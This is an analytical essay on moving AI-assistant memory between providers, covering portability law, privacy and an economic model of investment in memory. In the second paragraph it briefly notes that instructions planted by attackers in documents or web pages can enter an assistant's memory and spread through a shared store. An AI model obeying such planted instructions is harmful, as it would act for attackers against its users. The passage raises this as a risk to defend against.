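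European law gives people a right to obtain their data and pass it to another company. *Data Portability Revisited* (Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues, 2025) argues that these rules still favour companies, because data moves between systems that companies control. It proposes letting people gather their data in a secure space of their own. Google's import tool is not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, so a legal right to move data does not guarantee a convenient tool for doing so.

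Privacy is the strongest argument for caution. Copying a profile leaves two companies holding it unless the user deletes the original. Burke (2025), in *Fairness for niche users and providers*, therefore separates the question of whether a profile can move from whether the old provider must then erase it. A shared store avoids some of the copying but creates a valuable target for thieves. Loomba and Leong warn that instructions planted by attackers in a document or web page can end up in an assistant's memory. With a shared store, every connected assistant could read those instructions.

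Portability might also weaken the incentive to build good profiles. Chen, Qin and Lin (2026), in *Beyond Provenance*, model a memory that goes out of date unless both the user and the platform work to renew it. The platform licenses the memory to other firms, and each additional use exposes the user to some harm. In a simple case where the platform keeps all the revenue,

new memory = k_U(u − λn) + k_P n(1 − n)

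where n is the share of potential buyers who use the memory, u is the user's own benefit, λ is the harm from exposure, and k_U and k_P measure how productive the user's and the platform's efforts are. As n rises, the user has less reason to share and correct information. If the two are equally productive and 30% of buyers use the memory, wider use reduces new memory when λ is above 0.4. Once half of the buyers use it, any further spread reduces it.

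Chen and colleagues apply this result to portability, but it fits a market in personal data better than the case of a user changing assistants. In the formula, the user's benefit u stays the same however widely the memory spreads. But someone who moves a profile to a better assistant chose the recipient and benefits from the move, so they may have more reason to keep the profile accurate. The model also has a single platform, which has no reason to offer portability because doing so only makes it easier for users to leave. When several providers compete, each gains by making it easy for users to switch to its assistant, as the import tools show.

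Providers could still invest less if rivals can copy the results. How much users would lose depends on what the investment would have funded. A provider that can't rely on lock-in still has reason to pay for memory that noticeably improves answers, since users would otherwise leave for an assistant that has it. It has less reason to pay to store more detail about people's lives if that detail barely improves answers.
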